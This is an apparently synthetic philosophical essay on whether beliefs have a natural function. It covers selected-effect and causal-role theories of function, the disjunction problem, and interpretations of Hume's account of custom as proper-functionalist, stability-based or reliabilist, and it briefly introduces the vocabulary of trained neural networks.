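# What Beliefs Are For: Natural Function, Reliability and Content, in Minds and in Trained Networks

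## What does it mean to say that a belief has a function?

A belief is a mental state that can be true or false, such as the belief that it is raining. Some philosophers hold that beliefs, or the faculties that produce them, have a function in roughly the sense that a heart does, meaning that they are for something and can fail at it. On one common version, they are for giving accurate expectations about the world. Some readers find an early form of this idea in the eighteenth century, in David Hume's account of "custom", the tendency to expect observed regularities to continue. In the theory of knowledge, the idea offers a way to tell well-formed beliefs from badly formed ones. In the philosophy of mind, it may help explain how a state inside a head can be about something outside it. The idea also bears on artificial neural networks, whose internal states resemble beliefs in some respects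 but come from training, not evolution.

### Hearts, and two senses of "function"

A heart pumps blood, but it also thumps, takes up room in the chest and shows up on X-rays. To call pumping its function is to single out one of these effects and treat it as a standard the heart can fail to meet. If disease leaves a heart too weak to move blood around the body, pumping is still its function, which is why a doctor can call the heart defective. Something malfunctions when it has a function it is unable to perform. A heart that beat silently would be unusual, but no doctor would treat it for that, because thumping is not its function.

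Most philosophers want an account of function to make sense of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), they also want functions to explain something, and they want to distinguish functions from accidental benefits. Holding up glasses, for example, is not a function of noses, even though noses do it. Two accounts have dominated the discussion, and they disagree about malfunction.

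One of them is historical. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defines an organ's function, roughly, as whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, directly or through relatives, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Ancestral hearts thumped as reliably as they pumped, but the thumping did nothing for survival, so it doesn't help explain why there are hearts today. Functions in this sense are selected-effect functions, which many writers call etiological functions. Ruth Millikan, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, calls her version a "proper function".

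Neander's wording fits organs and genes. Others have widened it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) mentions versions that rely on learning, conditioning and the survival of some neural structures at the expense of others. The wider notion is more useful for beliefs. Under it, a thing's selected-effect function is the effect for which some past process kept or copied things of its type. When the process happened can also matter. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of the emu's ancestors for flight, but hardly anyone would say that an emu's wings are now for flying. Several philosophers therefore count only recent selection.

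On the rival account, a part's function does not depend on its history. Cummins (1975) argued in *Functional Analysis* that citing what a heart does cannot explain why the heart is there, but can explain how a larger system does what it does. His model is an assembly line, which can turn out a finished product because each worker or machine on it can do some simpler job. A worker's function is whichever of his many abilities is part of that explanation. In general, a part *x* has the function of doing *F* in a system *s*, relative to an analysis of a capacity of *s*, just in case *x* can do *F* in *s* and the analysis adequately explains that capacity partly by appeal to *x*'s ability to do *F*. For example, pumping is the heart's causal-role function in the circulatory system, relative to an analysis that adequately explains the system's capacity to carry food, oxygen and waste around the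 body partly by appeal to the heart's ability to pump.

Cummins imagined an analysis of the "circulatory noise" of mammals in which each organ contributes its own sound and the heart supplies the throb. Every statement in the analysis could be true, but he thought it too trivial to support a claim about function. An analysis, in his view, is worthwhile when it explains a sophisticated capacity through simpler ones of a different type, and this one only adds sounds together to make a sound. He allowed that if heartbeats turned out to have some psychological effect worth explaining, "noise-maker" would no longer seem an odd description of the heart. Causal-role functions are always relative to something an investigator wants to explain.

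The difference over malfunction comes from the requirement in Cummins's definition that *x* be capable of doing *F*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because it has a hole in its septum. On Cummins's definition, the heart lacks that function, so it cannot be failing to perform it. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, grants that rain clouds have the causal-role function of producing rain in the water cycle, but a cloud that drifts past without raining has not malfunctioned.

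A selected-effect function has no such clause, because it depends on what earlier hearts did, and nothing that happens to this heart can change that. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, made this the main argument for defining functions by history. A can opener that cannot open a can is still a can opener, and a diseased heart is still for pumping. She added that the success of most members of a category does not explain why the broken ones belong to it. In some categories, most members may not even work. A typical mating display, for example, may well fail to attract a mate.

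Nearly all philosophers agree that causal-role functions exclude malfunction, as Conley (2023) reports in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* before attacking the view. Conley objects that "capable of pumping" is incomplete until someone specifies the conditions. A failing heart cannot pump efficiently unaided, but it may with medication or surgery, just as a faulty carburettor can mix air and fuel in the right ratio once it is repaired. The same heart can therefore have the ability Cummins requires for a function, and still be defective because it cannot pump efficiently in normal circumstances. This is a fair objection to the usual argument, but it relies heavily on "normal circumstances". Millikan had already argued in 1989 that nobody can say what those are for a mouse without referring to the conditions in which mice actually lived and survived. Average conditions are not a substitute,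 because throwing all mice but one into outer space would change the average without changing the mouse left behind.

Basing function on history also has drawbacks. Suppose that molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of a living person. On Millikan's theory, the heart-like organ in the double's chest would have no function, because it was not copied from earlier hearts. She accepts this consequence. Dong and Piccinini give a more realistic case in *Rethinking Biological Functions*. On a historical theory, a new mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar has no function until selection has acted on it, even if it is useful immediately. They prefer to tie functions to what a type of trait regularly contributes to an organism's present goals, such as survival, and they argue that this also allows for malfunction.

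Some philosophers doubt that biology needs a notion of malfunction, though Neander thought it does. But any account of belief has to allow for beliefs going wrong, which is why most theories that explain belief by function have used the selected-effect kind. These theories need not reject the other kind. Millikan regards both as legitimate, with selected-effect functions explaining why a part is there and the other kind explaining how the whole works.

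### A norm without an "ought"

Philosophers use the word "norm" for the standard that a heart can fail to meet, but this norm is a fact about what past hearts did, not a value judgement. Millikan points out that "normative" applies to any measure from which actual cases can depart, as when someone looks at the evening sky and says it ought to be sunny tomorrow. The "proper" in her term "proper function" comes from the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", and implies no praise. For example, a tapeworm's hooks have the function of gripping the gut wall, so a hook too blunt to grip is defective, but it does not follow that anyone ought to repair it.

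Hume is the usual source for the warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is". Philosophers who explain the mind by functions try to heed it by treating claims about functions as claims about what is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may all agree that no "ought" follows from a function without a further premise. If beliefs have the function of being accurate, a false belief falls short of a standard in the way the blunt hook does, but that alone doesn't show that the believer did anything wrong or ought to think again.

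### Faculty, state and single belief

The claim that beliefs have a function can be about several things. It may be about a faculty that forms beliefs, such as vision, memory or what Hume called custom. It may be about belief as a kind of state, distinct from desire or hope, in which case the question is what creatures gain from having such states at all. Or it may be about a single belief, such as a woman's belief one evening that there is a cat under the hedge.

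A faculty's function is the easiest to explain, because a faculty is like an organ: creatures inherit it, and their ancestors had it long enough for selection to act. Belief as a kind of state may have a similar history. A single belief's function is harder to explain, because no ancestor ever had a belief about this hedge on this evening, so no past process can have favoured it. Millikan's answer is that the belief has what she calls a derived function. If a device has the function of bringing something about, and normally does so by producing items of a certain sort, then each item gets a function from the device, even if nothing like it has existed before. Similarly, the immune system can produce an antibody against a germ that no ancestor ever met, and it would be strange to deny that the antibody is for fighting that germ.

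A faculty and the beliefs it produces can succeed or fail separately. Millikan notes that a device may fail because the surrounding conditions are wrong, even when nothing is wrong with the device. Healthy eyes in bad light can lead to a false belief, and damaged eyes can lead to a true one by luck. So evidence that a faculty has the function of producing accurate beliefs, or that it works as it should, does not settle whether any particular belief is true.

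### What a belief is about, and how it can be wrong

Philosophers have used the idea of function to answer two different questions about belief. The first is what makes a belief well formed. A gambler who is certain that the next card is an ace has formed that belief badly, even though it is clear what he believes. The second is what gives a belief its content. The content of a state is what it represents as being so, and it determines what would make the state accurate or inaccurate. In the gambler's case, the second question is why his belief is about an ace rather than a king, or about anything at all. The question of content comes first in one respect, because we cannot check whether a way of forming beliefs mostly leads to true ones without knowing what those beliefs are about.

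The woman at the hedge, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Joan, has seen a small fox but believes that a cat is there. This is misrepresentation, because her belief has the content that a cat is present when none is. Many philosophers regard the possibility of such error as essential to representation. It would be hard to count a state as a belief about cats if it could not be wrong about them.

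If a state meant whatever causes it, Joan's mistaken belief about the fox would count as true. The view is a natural starting point, since cats usually cause Joan's cat beliefs and those beliefs are about cats. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who worked on this problem in the 1980s, called a strict version of it the crude causal theory, on which a state represents that a cat is present if and only if the presence of a cat always causes it. But the small fox caused the same type of state in Joan, so on this theory the state cannot mean that a cat is present. The nearest content that fits all the causes is that a cat or a small fox is present, which is true when Joan sees the fox.

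The fox example generalizes. Let *C* be the collection of everything that ever causes the state, and let the state's content be that something in *C* is present. Whatever causes the state belongs to *C* by definition, so the state is accurate every time it occurs. Each apparent mistake just adds another item to a list joined by "or". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement built with "or". Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a term that both dogs and blows to the head can set off. The difficulty is to explain why the term means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head".

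One repair is to count only what causes the state in favourable situations, such as good light and close range, where foxes are not mistaken for cats. But if favourable situations are defined as those in which only cats cause cat beliefs, the theory assumes the content it was meant to explain. Functions can be used to define them without mentioning content, for instance as situations in which the visual system does what selection favoured it for doing. Theories of this kind are called teleosemantic, and they are meant to explain how beliefs can be false in terms of malfunction and related failures.

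### The vocabulary of trained networks

An artificial neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Large language models have billions of them or more. Given an input such as a passage of text, the network performs multiplications and additions in a series of layers, and the intermediate results are its activations. Activations change with the input while the weights stay fixed, so the weights are closer to a faculty and a pattern of activations is closer to a single belief, if the comparison holds at all. Researchers call a direction or pattern in the activations a feature when they treat it as one unit of representation. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the target. In pretraining on text, the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the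 negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Gradient descent then calculates how a slight change in each weight *w* would affect the loss *L*, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weight is *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this over enormous quantities of text. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights with a smaller, more selective set of material, such as model answers to questions or ratings of the network's own answers. In its basic form, the procedure repeatedly alters a single set of weights rather than keeping a population of rival networks.

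## Did Hume think that beliefs have the natural function of giving accurate expectations?

David Hume came close to saying that beliefs have this function in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He wrote that custom makes our thoughts correspond to the course of nature, and that human beings could not survive without it. But he did not call this a function, and interpreters disagree about whether he was only describing how the mind works or also explaining why we are entitled to trust it.

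### A step that no argument supports

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Someone who has often eaten bread expects the next loaf to be nourishing, and Hume is willing to grant that the inference is just. But he cannot find an argument that leads from the loaves we have eaten to the next one. It can't be a strict proof, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change. We can easily conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire. An argument from experience would have to assume that the future will resemble the past, which is what it is meant to establish.

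Hume also doubts that people get their expectations from argument. Reasoning would lead us to the same conclusion from one case as from a hundred exactly like it, yet we become confident only after many. A small child who has touched a candle flame keeps away from candles, and it would be absurd to credit the child with an argument that philosophers cannot find. Hume concludes that we make such inferences from custom, though he does not claim to know what causes custom.

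This is a surprising start for a book that ends by endorsing most of the sciences. Cottrell (2024) points out in *Natural Teleology in Hume's "Sceptical Solution"* that Hume's last section includes history, geography, astronomy, politics and chemistry among the proper subjects of enquiry. When Hume advises his readers to burn worthless books, he spares those that reason from experience. He must therefore think that custom can somehow make induction respectable. Early in section 5 he promises to find a principle with "equal weight and authority" to argument. He then identifies this principle as custom, but is much less clear about where its authority comes from.

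### The last two paragraphs of section 5

The closing paragraphs of section 5 (5.21 and 5.22) are the passages that most suggest a natural function. In 5.21, Hume observes "a kind of pre-established harmony" between events in the world and the order in which our thoughts occur. He says that although we do not know the forces that govern nature, custom has made our thoughts follow its course. If seeing one thing did not immediately make us think of what usually goes with it, we would know only what we now perceive or remember. We could not fit means to ends, or do anything to obtain what is good and avoid what is bad. Hume therefore calls the correspondence necessary to the survival of our species. He adds that people who enjoy contemplating final causes, the purposes for which things exist, will find plenty to admire here.

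In 5.22 Hume considers why the inference should come from custom and not from reason. Reason is slow, absent in early infancy and often mistaken. He suggests that securing something so essential by an instinct that works from the beginning of life, and does not depend on argument, better fits "the ordinary wisdom of nature". Just as we can use our limbs without knowing about the muscles and nerves that move them, nature has given us an instinct that carries our thoughts along a course matching that of external objects, although we do not know the forces behind that course.

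A modern biologist might explain an organ's function in much the same way, by describing what it does, why the creature needs it and why nothing else would do as well. But there are reasons for caution. "Pre-established harmony" was the philosopher Leibniz's name for an agreement between mind and body that God had supposedly arranged in advance, and Cottrell accepts that Hume is partly joking at Leibniz's expense. Hume's remark about final causes concerns what other people enjoy. He also introduces 5.22 as further confirmation of his theory that custom, rather than reason, produces our inferences. This claim about causes could be true even if custom had no authority.

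The position of the two paragraphs is also a reason not to rely heavily on them. They come in the second part of section 5, and at the end of the first part Hume tells readers with no taste for abstract speculation that they can skip the rest of the section and still understand the enquiries that follow. This would be odd advice if the second part contained his main reason for trusting induction.

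In both paragraphs, Hume describes what a faculty, custom, does for us. As Cottrell notes, he does not explicitly give beliefs themselves a function in the *Enquiry*. If he thought anything had the function of giving accurate expectations, it was custom.

### Four sources of authority

Cottrell's reading begins with the word "foundation". When Hume asks what the foundation of our conclusions from experience is, Cottrell takes him to be asking both how the mind reaches them and what gives them warrant, the good standing that sound reasoning has and a wild guess lacks. Don Garrett, another Hume scholar, thinks Hume is asking only the first question. Cottrell's evidence includes Hume's remark that a person who cannot trace a belief back to anything she perceives or remembers must admit that it is "entirely without foundation". If a foundation were only a cause, she would be admitting that nothing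 caused her belief, which would be plainly false, since wishful thinking may have caused it. She must instead be admitting that she is not entitled to it.

On this reading, section 5 should explain why custom can give warrant, and Cottrell finds four possible explanations there. The first is that custom is useful, since we could not act without it. Some scholars build on this by connecting induction with wisdom, which Hume counts as a personal merit because it is useful to the person who has it. The second is that custom is unavoidable. Once we have seen flame and heat together often enough, we can no more help expecting heat from the next flame than we can help loving someone who treats us well. Third, Hume suggests that custom is reliable, in that the expectations it produces mostly come true, and several scholars have read him as a reliabilist for this reason. The fourth is the suggestion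 in 5.22 that nature gave us custom for a purpose.

Hume might have thought that each of these adds some authority, but Cottrell prefers to base all of that authority on the last. He argues that custom has the natural function of reliably giving us true beliefs about ordinary things we have not observed, and that an inductive inference has warrant if and only if it is an example of custom performing this function well. This would make Hume a proper functionalist, someone who holds that a belief has warrant when the faculty that formed it works as it should. The child who avoids candles can then have warrant for expecting pain, even though she could not give a reason and has never heard of custom.

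The other three features still matter. Utility explains why supplying true beliefs counts as a function. An appendix can become blocked and swell, but that isn't its function, because swelling does the body no good. Cottrell argues that custom's function is more specific than keeping us alive. Otherwise the heart and the lungs would also share a single function, when in fact the heart keeps us alive by circulating blood and the lungs by taking in oxygen. Custom does it by supplying true beliefs. Unavoidability makes custom better at this. Reasoning often goes wrong, so if it could switch custom off, bad reasoning would often do so just when custom was about to supply a true belief.

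Custom's function has to be producing true beliefs reliably, not merely producing some. Some things can fulfill their function while nearly always failing. Cottrell borrows an example that goes back to Millikan, in which sperm have the function of fertilizing an egg and do their job if two or three in a trillion succeed. But a person whose expectations came true that rarely would soon die.

This suggests that reliability may be the real source of warrant and that function adds nothing. If a faculty had the function of producing false beliefs and was good at it, it would be strange to say that those beliefs had warrant. Cottrell answers that a faculty which gave us mostly false beliefs about the unobserved would be fatal, so it could not have that function. He makes an exception for helpful falsehoods. If a faculty made people overestimate their abilities and they achieved more as a result,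 producing those overestimates might well be its function, and they would have a kind of authority, though a practical one. Custom's authority is epistemic, meaning that it concerns truth and knowledge, because custom has the function of producing true beliefs.

The answer concedes that function alone gives a faculty some authority, but not the kind a theory of knowledge needs, which requires the connection with truth. It also relies on the disputed assumption that survival depends on true beliefs rather than merely useful ones. The main attraction of Cottrell's reading is that it explains why Hume mentions four such different merits of custom in one short section.

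This reading of Hume does not settle what makes something a function. Hume wrote more than a century before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, so he cannot have had selected-effect functions in mind. Cottrell ties functions to survival and reproduction without offering a full theory. If functions depend on history, the organs of an accidental double of a living person have no functions. Cottrell allows that the double's inductive reasoning might then lack warrant, even if everything in his head were the same as in the original's.

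### Why warrant stops at common life

In the last section of the *Enquiry*, Hume recommends what he calls mitigated scepticism, which includes confining our enquiries to "common life" and leaving alone questions such as the origin of worlds, because the human understanding is not "fitted" for them. Cottrell takes this to be a claim about function and finds similar language elsewhere in Hume. In the essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume says that a man with a fever would not insist on his own judgement of flavours, because only an organ in a sound state can provide a standard. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he gives reason and taste distinct "offices". Reason discovers how things stand in nature, and taste gives us feelings of beauty and virtue.

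If custom has a function, we can more easily see why there should be a limit. We need custom because our actions depend on things we have not yet observed, such as how a fire, an animal or another person will behave. Our survival does not depend on beliefs about the origin of the universe, so Cottrell infers that custom's function does not include supplying them. When we use custom to form such beliefs anyway, it is not working as it should, and the beliefs have no warrant.

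This would undermine a popular argument for the existence of God. In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, the character Cleanthes observes that means are suited to ends throughout nature, and infers that an intelligent being designed it. Custom is an example of means suited to ends, but its ends are those of everyday life. According to Cottrell, Cleanthes cannot have warrant for both his premise and his inference.

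The argument is hard to reconcile with some of Hume's own examples. His list of proper subjects includes astronomy. In section 5, he says that conclusions from experience assure us of events in the "most distant places and most remote ages", and he imagines a man who finds the ruins of grand buildings in a desert and concludes that civilized people once lived there, which nobody needs to know to survive. Cottrell could reply that buildings and builders are ordinary things, and that the limit excludes only extraordinary ones, such as creators of worlds. But then the limit depends on the kind of thing we are reasoning about, or on how much experience we have had of it, and the needs of survival no longer explain where it falls.

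### Meeker's objections

Kevin Meeker had already argued against readings of this kind in a 2006 article, *Was Hume a Proper Functionalist?*, to which Cottrell replies. One of Meeker's doubts is that Hume would seem to be ignoring his own warning about "is" and "ought" if he went from what custom does to how we should reason. Cottrell responds that the warning appears only in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), which Hume came to regard as a juvenile work. Besides, Hume asked writers to notice and explain the step from "is" to "ought", and did not clearly forbid it. And if a statement about something's function is already normative, as Jessica Spector has proposed, there is no step to explain.

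Meeker thinks that Spector's proposal only moves the problem, because claims about what our faculties are for must come from plain facts about human beings. Cottrell doubts that a proper functionalist has to accept this. The problem would largely disappear if warrant were a norm only in the way a heart's function is, with no "ought" attached. But such a norm may be too weak for Cottrell, who wants to explain why Hume recommends some enquiries and tells us to give up others.

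Another doubt comes from Hume's 1739 letter to the philosopher Francis Hutcheson. Hutcheson had based his idea of what is natural on final causes, which Hume called "pretty uncertain and unphilosophical". Hume asked whether the end of man is happiness or virtue, this life or the next. Meeker suggests that Hume would object in the same way to asking whether we are designed for happiness or for truth. Cottrell replies that Hume was asking about the purpose of a whole human being, and that a person can decline to answer that and still hold that lungs or custom have a function. This reply deals well with Hume's questions, but his complaint was about final causes in general, and when he mentioned them again in 5.21, he left it to others to delight in them.

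Meeker relies more on an argument about possibility. Hume claims that nobody can infer an effect from its cause without experience. He also holds that whatever we can distinctly conceive is possible, and we can conceive of people with a faculty whose function is to form true beliefs about causes and effects before any experience of them. Such people would expect heat the first time they saw a fire. If a belief is warranted whenever the right faculty is working as it should, their belief would be warranted. Causal inference without experience could therefore have warrant, and a central argument of the *Enquiry* would fail. Meeker concludes that Hume cannot have been a proper functionalist.

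Cottrell replies that Hume was asking about our reasoning, so he needs to show only that we do not have such a faculty. For example, people who see two smooth pieces of marble placed together for the first time do not expect them to stick. This leaves open whether we have inborn expectations about a few familiar things, such as fire and heat. If we do, either the mind has a separate basic law for every such pair, which goes against Hume's preference for simple and general explanations, or some mechanism produces all these expectations. The mechanism might be an insight into why fire must produce heat, but Hume denies that we have any such insight. It might instead be a set of inborn instructions, such as to expect heat on seeing fire, but the mind could not contain these without ideas of fire and heat, and Hume holds that we have no ideas before experience.

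This makes Hume consistent, which is all Cottrell needs. But it makes the need for experience a fact about how human minds happen to work, and the argument for that need now depends partly on Hume's theory of where ideas come from.

### Loeb's alternative: steadiness

Louis Loeb also finds a natural function for belief in Hume, but one other than accuracy. He relies mainly on the *Treatise*. In *Of the influence of belief*, a section of its first book, Hume asks how thoughts of pleasure and pain affect the will. If only present sensations moved us, we would foresee disasters and do nothing to avoid them. If every idea moved us, we would never have a moment's peace, because images of good and bad things are always wandering through the mind. Nature, he says, has therefore "chosen a medium", in which ideas that we believe affect us much as sensations do, though less strongly, while idle fictions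 do not.

According to Loeb (2001), in *Integrating Hume's Accounts of Belief and Justification*, Hume took beliefs to be steady dispositions whose natural function is to have a steady influence on the will and on action. Conflict between beliefs interferes with this influence. For example, a man who keeps changing his mind about whether the ice will hold cannot act consistently on either opinion. Loeb thinks that Hume's judgements about good and bad beliefs also depend on stability. In the theory that Loeb (2002) attributes to Hume, a belief is justified if it results from a mechanism that tends to produce stable beliefs. This definition does not involve truth, and a false belief could guide someone steadily for life if nothing disturbed it.

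One difficulty is that Hume defines a belief as a lively idea, which sounds like a passing mental event rather than a disposition. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Loeb's *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise* raises this objection, but notes Loeb's reply that lively ideas are how the steady dispositions show themselves.

The passage about disasters is also hard to read without bringing in truth, since only accurate foresight would help us avoid them. Frederick Schmitt, who reads Hume as a reliabilist, argues that belief has the further function of guiding the will by foresight. Loeb (2004), in *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise, Another Look*, agrees that successful guidance is a theme of the passage. But in the next paragraph, where Hume concludes what belief is, he mentions only its vividness and its influence on the mind. Loeb adds that Hume could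 not have thought it essential to belief that the believer should try to regulate it by evidence, because animals lack the sophistication this requires and Hume insists that they have beliefs. This is a good argument about what believers do, but it leaves open what their faculties are for, since something can have a function without trying to do anything, as a heart does.

Scepticism poses a problem for the stability account. At the end of the first book of the *Treatise*, Hume reports that intense reflection on his own reasoning leaves him ready to reject every belief. In his book, Loeb concluded that a person who ever reflects this intensely has no justified beliefs, even at other times. He later gave this up in response to Schmitt. Justification might depend on how stable a mechanism's products are on average over the person's life, or during the period when the person holds the belief.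 On the second version, a philosopher's belief that bread will nourish her loses its justification while she is absorbed in sceptical arguments, and regains it when she stops thinking about them.

Loeb accepts that Hume thought custom reliable, citing 5.21 as evidence. He suggests that Hume nevertheless writes much more about stability than about truth because he had no way of explaining why custom should be reliable. Many of Hume's predecessors could appeal to God's goodness, but Hume was far from such views, and he lived a century too early to appeal to evolution. He could, however, observe that conflicting beliefs make people uneasy and that this uneasiness leads them to change their minds. Loeb speculates that the feeling may be an evolved signal that something is wrong with the way a belief was formed. He thinks it fair to say that Hume was groping towards a theory based on reliability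 or proper function, which Hume was not in a position to state.

This is a plausible account of Hume's caution, though Cottrell could still be partly right. Loeb draws mostly on the *Treatise* and Cottrell on the *Enquiry*, so Hume may have emphasized steadiness in the first book and accuracy in the second.

### Does nature answer the sceptic?

An older reading of Hume appeals to nature but not to functions. Norman Kemp Smith in 1905, and Peter Strawson in the 1980s, read him as answering scepticism by pointing out that nature compels us to believe. On this reading, we may ignore the sceptic's doubts because nobody can sustain them for long. Millican (2025), in *Hume, Naturalism and Scepticism*, argues that this is not Hume's answer.

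In the last section of the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines a sceptic who objects that custom is an instinct and, like other instincts, may be "fallacious and deceitful". Hume replies that no lasting good could come of such scepticism, and that all human life would perish if everyone lived by it. He also says that nature is always too strong for principle. Millican regards this as an aside that explains only why we need not fear that people will starve themselves over a philosophical argument. Hume's main point would be just as good if people could starve themselves for that reason.

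Millican finds the background to this reply earlier in the same section, where Hume rejects Descartes's demand that we prove our faculties trustworthy before we rely on them. Any such proof would have to use those faculties. As Millican understands him, Hume would instead trust them by default and stop only if experience showed that they were defective. The sceptic has shown that we cannot justify assuming that the future will resemble the past, but this gives us no practical reason to stop assuming it, and we would lose everything if we did.

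Hume's discussion of the external world also counts against the older reading. In the *Treatise* he says that nearly everyone takes their own perceptions to be objects that go on existing when nobody perceives them. He thinks this belief is natural and almost irresistible, but that a little reflection shows it to be false. Millican points out that Hume ends the discussion close to despair, and does not defend the belief on the ground that it is natural.

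Cottrell's reading survives most of these objections. He does not say that custom has authority because we cannot resist it, and he can accept that other natural tendencies lead us into error. Millican's alternative explanation of how Hume could get from his doubts to his endorsement of science is a more serious problem. If default trust is enough, together with what we would lose without induction, then 5.21 and 5.22 do not have to supply any warrant. Hume could have meant them simply as further evidence that our expectations come from an instinct. Read literally, 5.22 does give that instinct a purpose, because Hume says that nature implanted it to secure an inference we cannot live without. But Cottrell adds the claim that the inference has warrant because the instinct has a purpose, which Hume does not say there.

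## Is a belief well formed because its source is reliable, or because its source works as it should?

Custom may deserve our trust simply because the expectations it produces mostly come true, rather than because it has a natural purpose. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when the process that formed it mostly yields true beliefs, whatever that process is for. Proper functionalists reply that a process could be reliable by accident. The two views rarely disagree about everyday beliefs, because healthy eyes and memories are reliable and also do what they are for. Philosophers have therefore compared them on stranger cases, in which a process is reliable without doing what it is for, or does what it is for without being reliable.

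### Hume as a reliabilist

The fullest reliabilist reading of Hume is Schmitt's *Hume's Epistemology in the Treatise* (2014). Schmitt believes that Hume wanted to give causal inference a standing comparable to that of demonstration, the strict proof of mathematics. As Qu (2021) summarizes the argument in *Hume and Reliabilism*, the two kinds of reasoning work very differently in the mind, so whatever makes both of them good must lie outside their inner workings. Schmitt proposes that they are good because they tend to produce true beliefs. Hume's vocabulary gives this reading some support. According to Rocknak (2015), in *Review Essay of Frederick Schmitt's Hume's Epistemology in the Treatise*, Schmitt finds that Hume typically means "true" or "accurate" when he calls an idea or a definition "just". Rocknak complains, however, that Schmitt sometimes bases his interpretation more on his own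 framework than on the text.

On the definition Schmitt attributes to Hume, a belief is defeasibly justified, meaning justified unless something counts against it, if and only if it results from a reliable operation. It is justified overall if and only if it is defeasibly justified and the believer has no good doubts available that defeat it. Meeker (2014), reviewing *Hume's Epistemology in the Treatise*, objects to the clause about doubts. Schmitt admits he can find no evidence that Hume derived it from reliability, so the account is not purely reliabilist. Many rival theories also give truth some role in justification, and Meeker thinks an impure version of reliabilism is hard to tell apart from them.

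Schmitt thinks that for Hume beliefs have the natural function of motivating us to avoid calamities, which they fulfil by being true, and that causal inference therefore has, in an extended sense, the function of reliably producing true beliefs. This is very close to what Cottrell says about custom. But Schmitt denies that Hume could have defined justification by this function, because the definition would be circular. As Cottrell reports the argument, an operation gets its function from the beliefs it produces, and beliefs have the function of foresight, which includes coming from an operation that justifies them. We would then need to know which operations justify beliefs before we could say what function any of them has.

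Cottrell replies that Schmitt's evidence comes only from the *Treatise*, whereas in the *Enquiry* faculties have their functions in their own right. The *Treatise* account also avoids circularity if foresight just means having true beliefs about the future in time to act on them, because the definition of an operation's function then doesn't mention justification.

In an earlier book, *Knowledge and Belief* (1992), Schmitt rejected a natural-function reading of a passage in the *Treatise* that other scholars rely on. Hume says there that someone who hears a voice in the dark and concludes that a person is nearby reasons "justly and naturally". Someone tormented by a fear of ghosts in the dark may also reason naturally, but only in the sense in which a disease is natural. The comparison with disease suggests a faculty that is out of order, but people who fear ghosts in the dark are also nearly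 always wrong, so a reliabilist can explain Hume's verdict equally well.

### Reliability, and evidence of it

Qu agrees that Hume evaluates the processes that produce beliefs more fundamentally than the beliefs themselves. Hume thought that moral praise and blame belong to a person's lasting character, because actions are too brief to be their basis. Qu suggests that the same reasoning applies to beliefs, which Hume saw as passing events in the mind.

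In the *Treatise*, Hume is less convinced that reliability makes a process good. At the end of its first book, he asks by what criterion he could recognize the truth even if he happened upon it, and says he can give no reason to assent to his most careful reasoning. Schmitt takes him to mean only that he lacks a reason of the kind John Locke required, in which an intermediate idea links premise to conclusion. Meeker points out that there is no sign of this restriction in the passage. Qu thinks Hume meant that he had no reason at all. On Qu's reading, Hume wanted a theory of justification tied to truth, but gave up when he could find no reason to think his faculties reliable. He then adopted the principle that we ought to assent to reason where it "is lively, and mixes itself with some propensity". Qu thinks these propensities are passions such as curiosity and ambition, which are poor guides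 to truth. For example, ambition may lead a woman to believe a baseless rumour that she is about to be promoted.

Qu finds a two-stage theory in the *Enquiry*. In the first stage, we trust our faculties by default, a view Millican also finds there. In the second, we use the faculties to examine one another and keep trusting those that turn out to be reliable. An oar that looks bent in water shows that reason must sometimes correct the senses, but it is no ground for giving up the senses altogether. Qu denies that this is circular, because the initial trust is weaker than the final justification and does not depend on it.

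This differs from ordinary reliabilism, which requires that a process be reliable but not that anyone have evidence of it. Qu notices that Hume, in praising the match between our thoughts and the course of nature, says that "we find" it, which implies that someone has looked. Qu used to compare this with theories on which each believer relies on her memory of how well her senses have done. He now prefers a comparison with "approved-list" reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that investigation has put on a list. On this view, a small child's expectation that a flame will burn can be justified even though she has never checked her own record, because other people have checked the process she uses. Kearney, in *Doxastic Normativity in Hume*, moves further from ordinary reliabilism. He argues that Hume suspends judgement about whether any belief is justified,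 and prefers some methods to others for their "apparent reliability" in predicting and controlling events.

### Goldman's conditions

Modern process reliabilism begins with Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman wanted to say when a belief is justified without using words such as "evidence" or "good reason", which already assume the notion of justification. He noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the processes that cause it.

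Let *r*(*T*, *E*) be the proportion of true beliefs among all those that a type of process *T* produces in an environment *E*. If *T* does not start from other beliefs, as perception usually does not, it is reliable when *r* is high enough. Reasoning and memory do start from other beliefs, and even good reasoning can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion. For these processes, *r* therefore covers only the cases in which the starting beliefs were true, and Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable when this *r* is high enough. In his theory, a belief is justified if and only if every process in its history is reliable or conditionally reliable. Goldman leaves the threshold vague, but it is below 1, so a justified belief can be false. He admits that a long chain of reliable processes can be unreliable as a whole. If each of ten steps preserves truth nine times in ten, independently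 of the others, all ten will do so only about 35% of the time, but the theory still counts the conclusion as justified.

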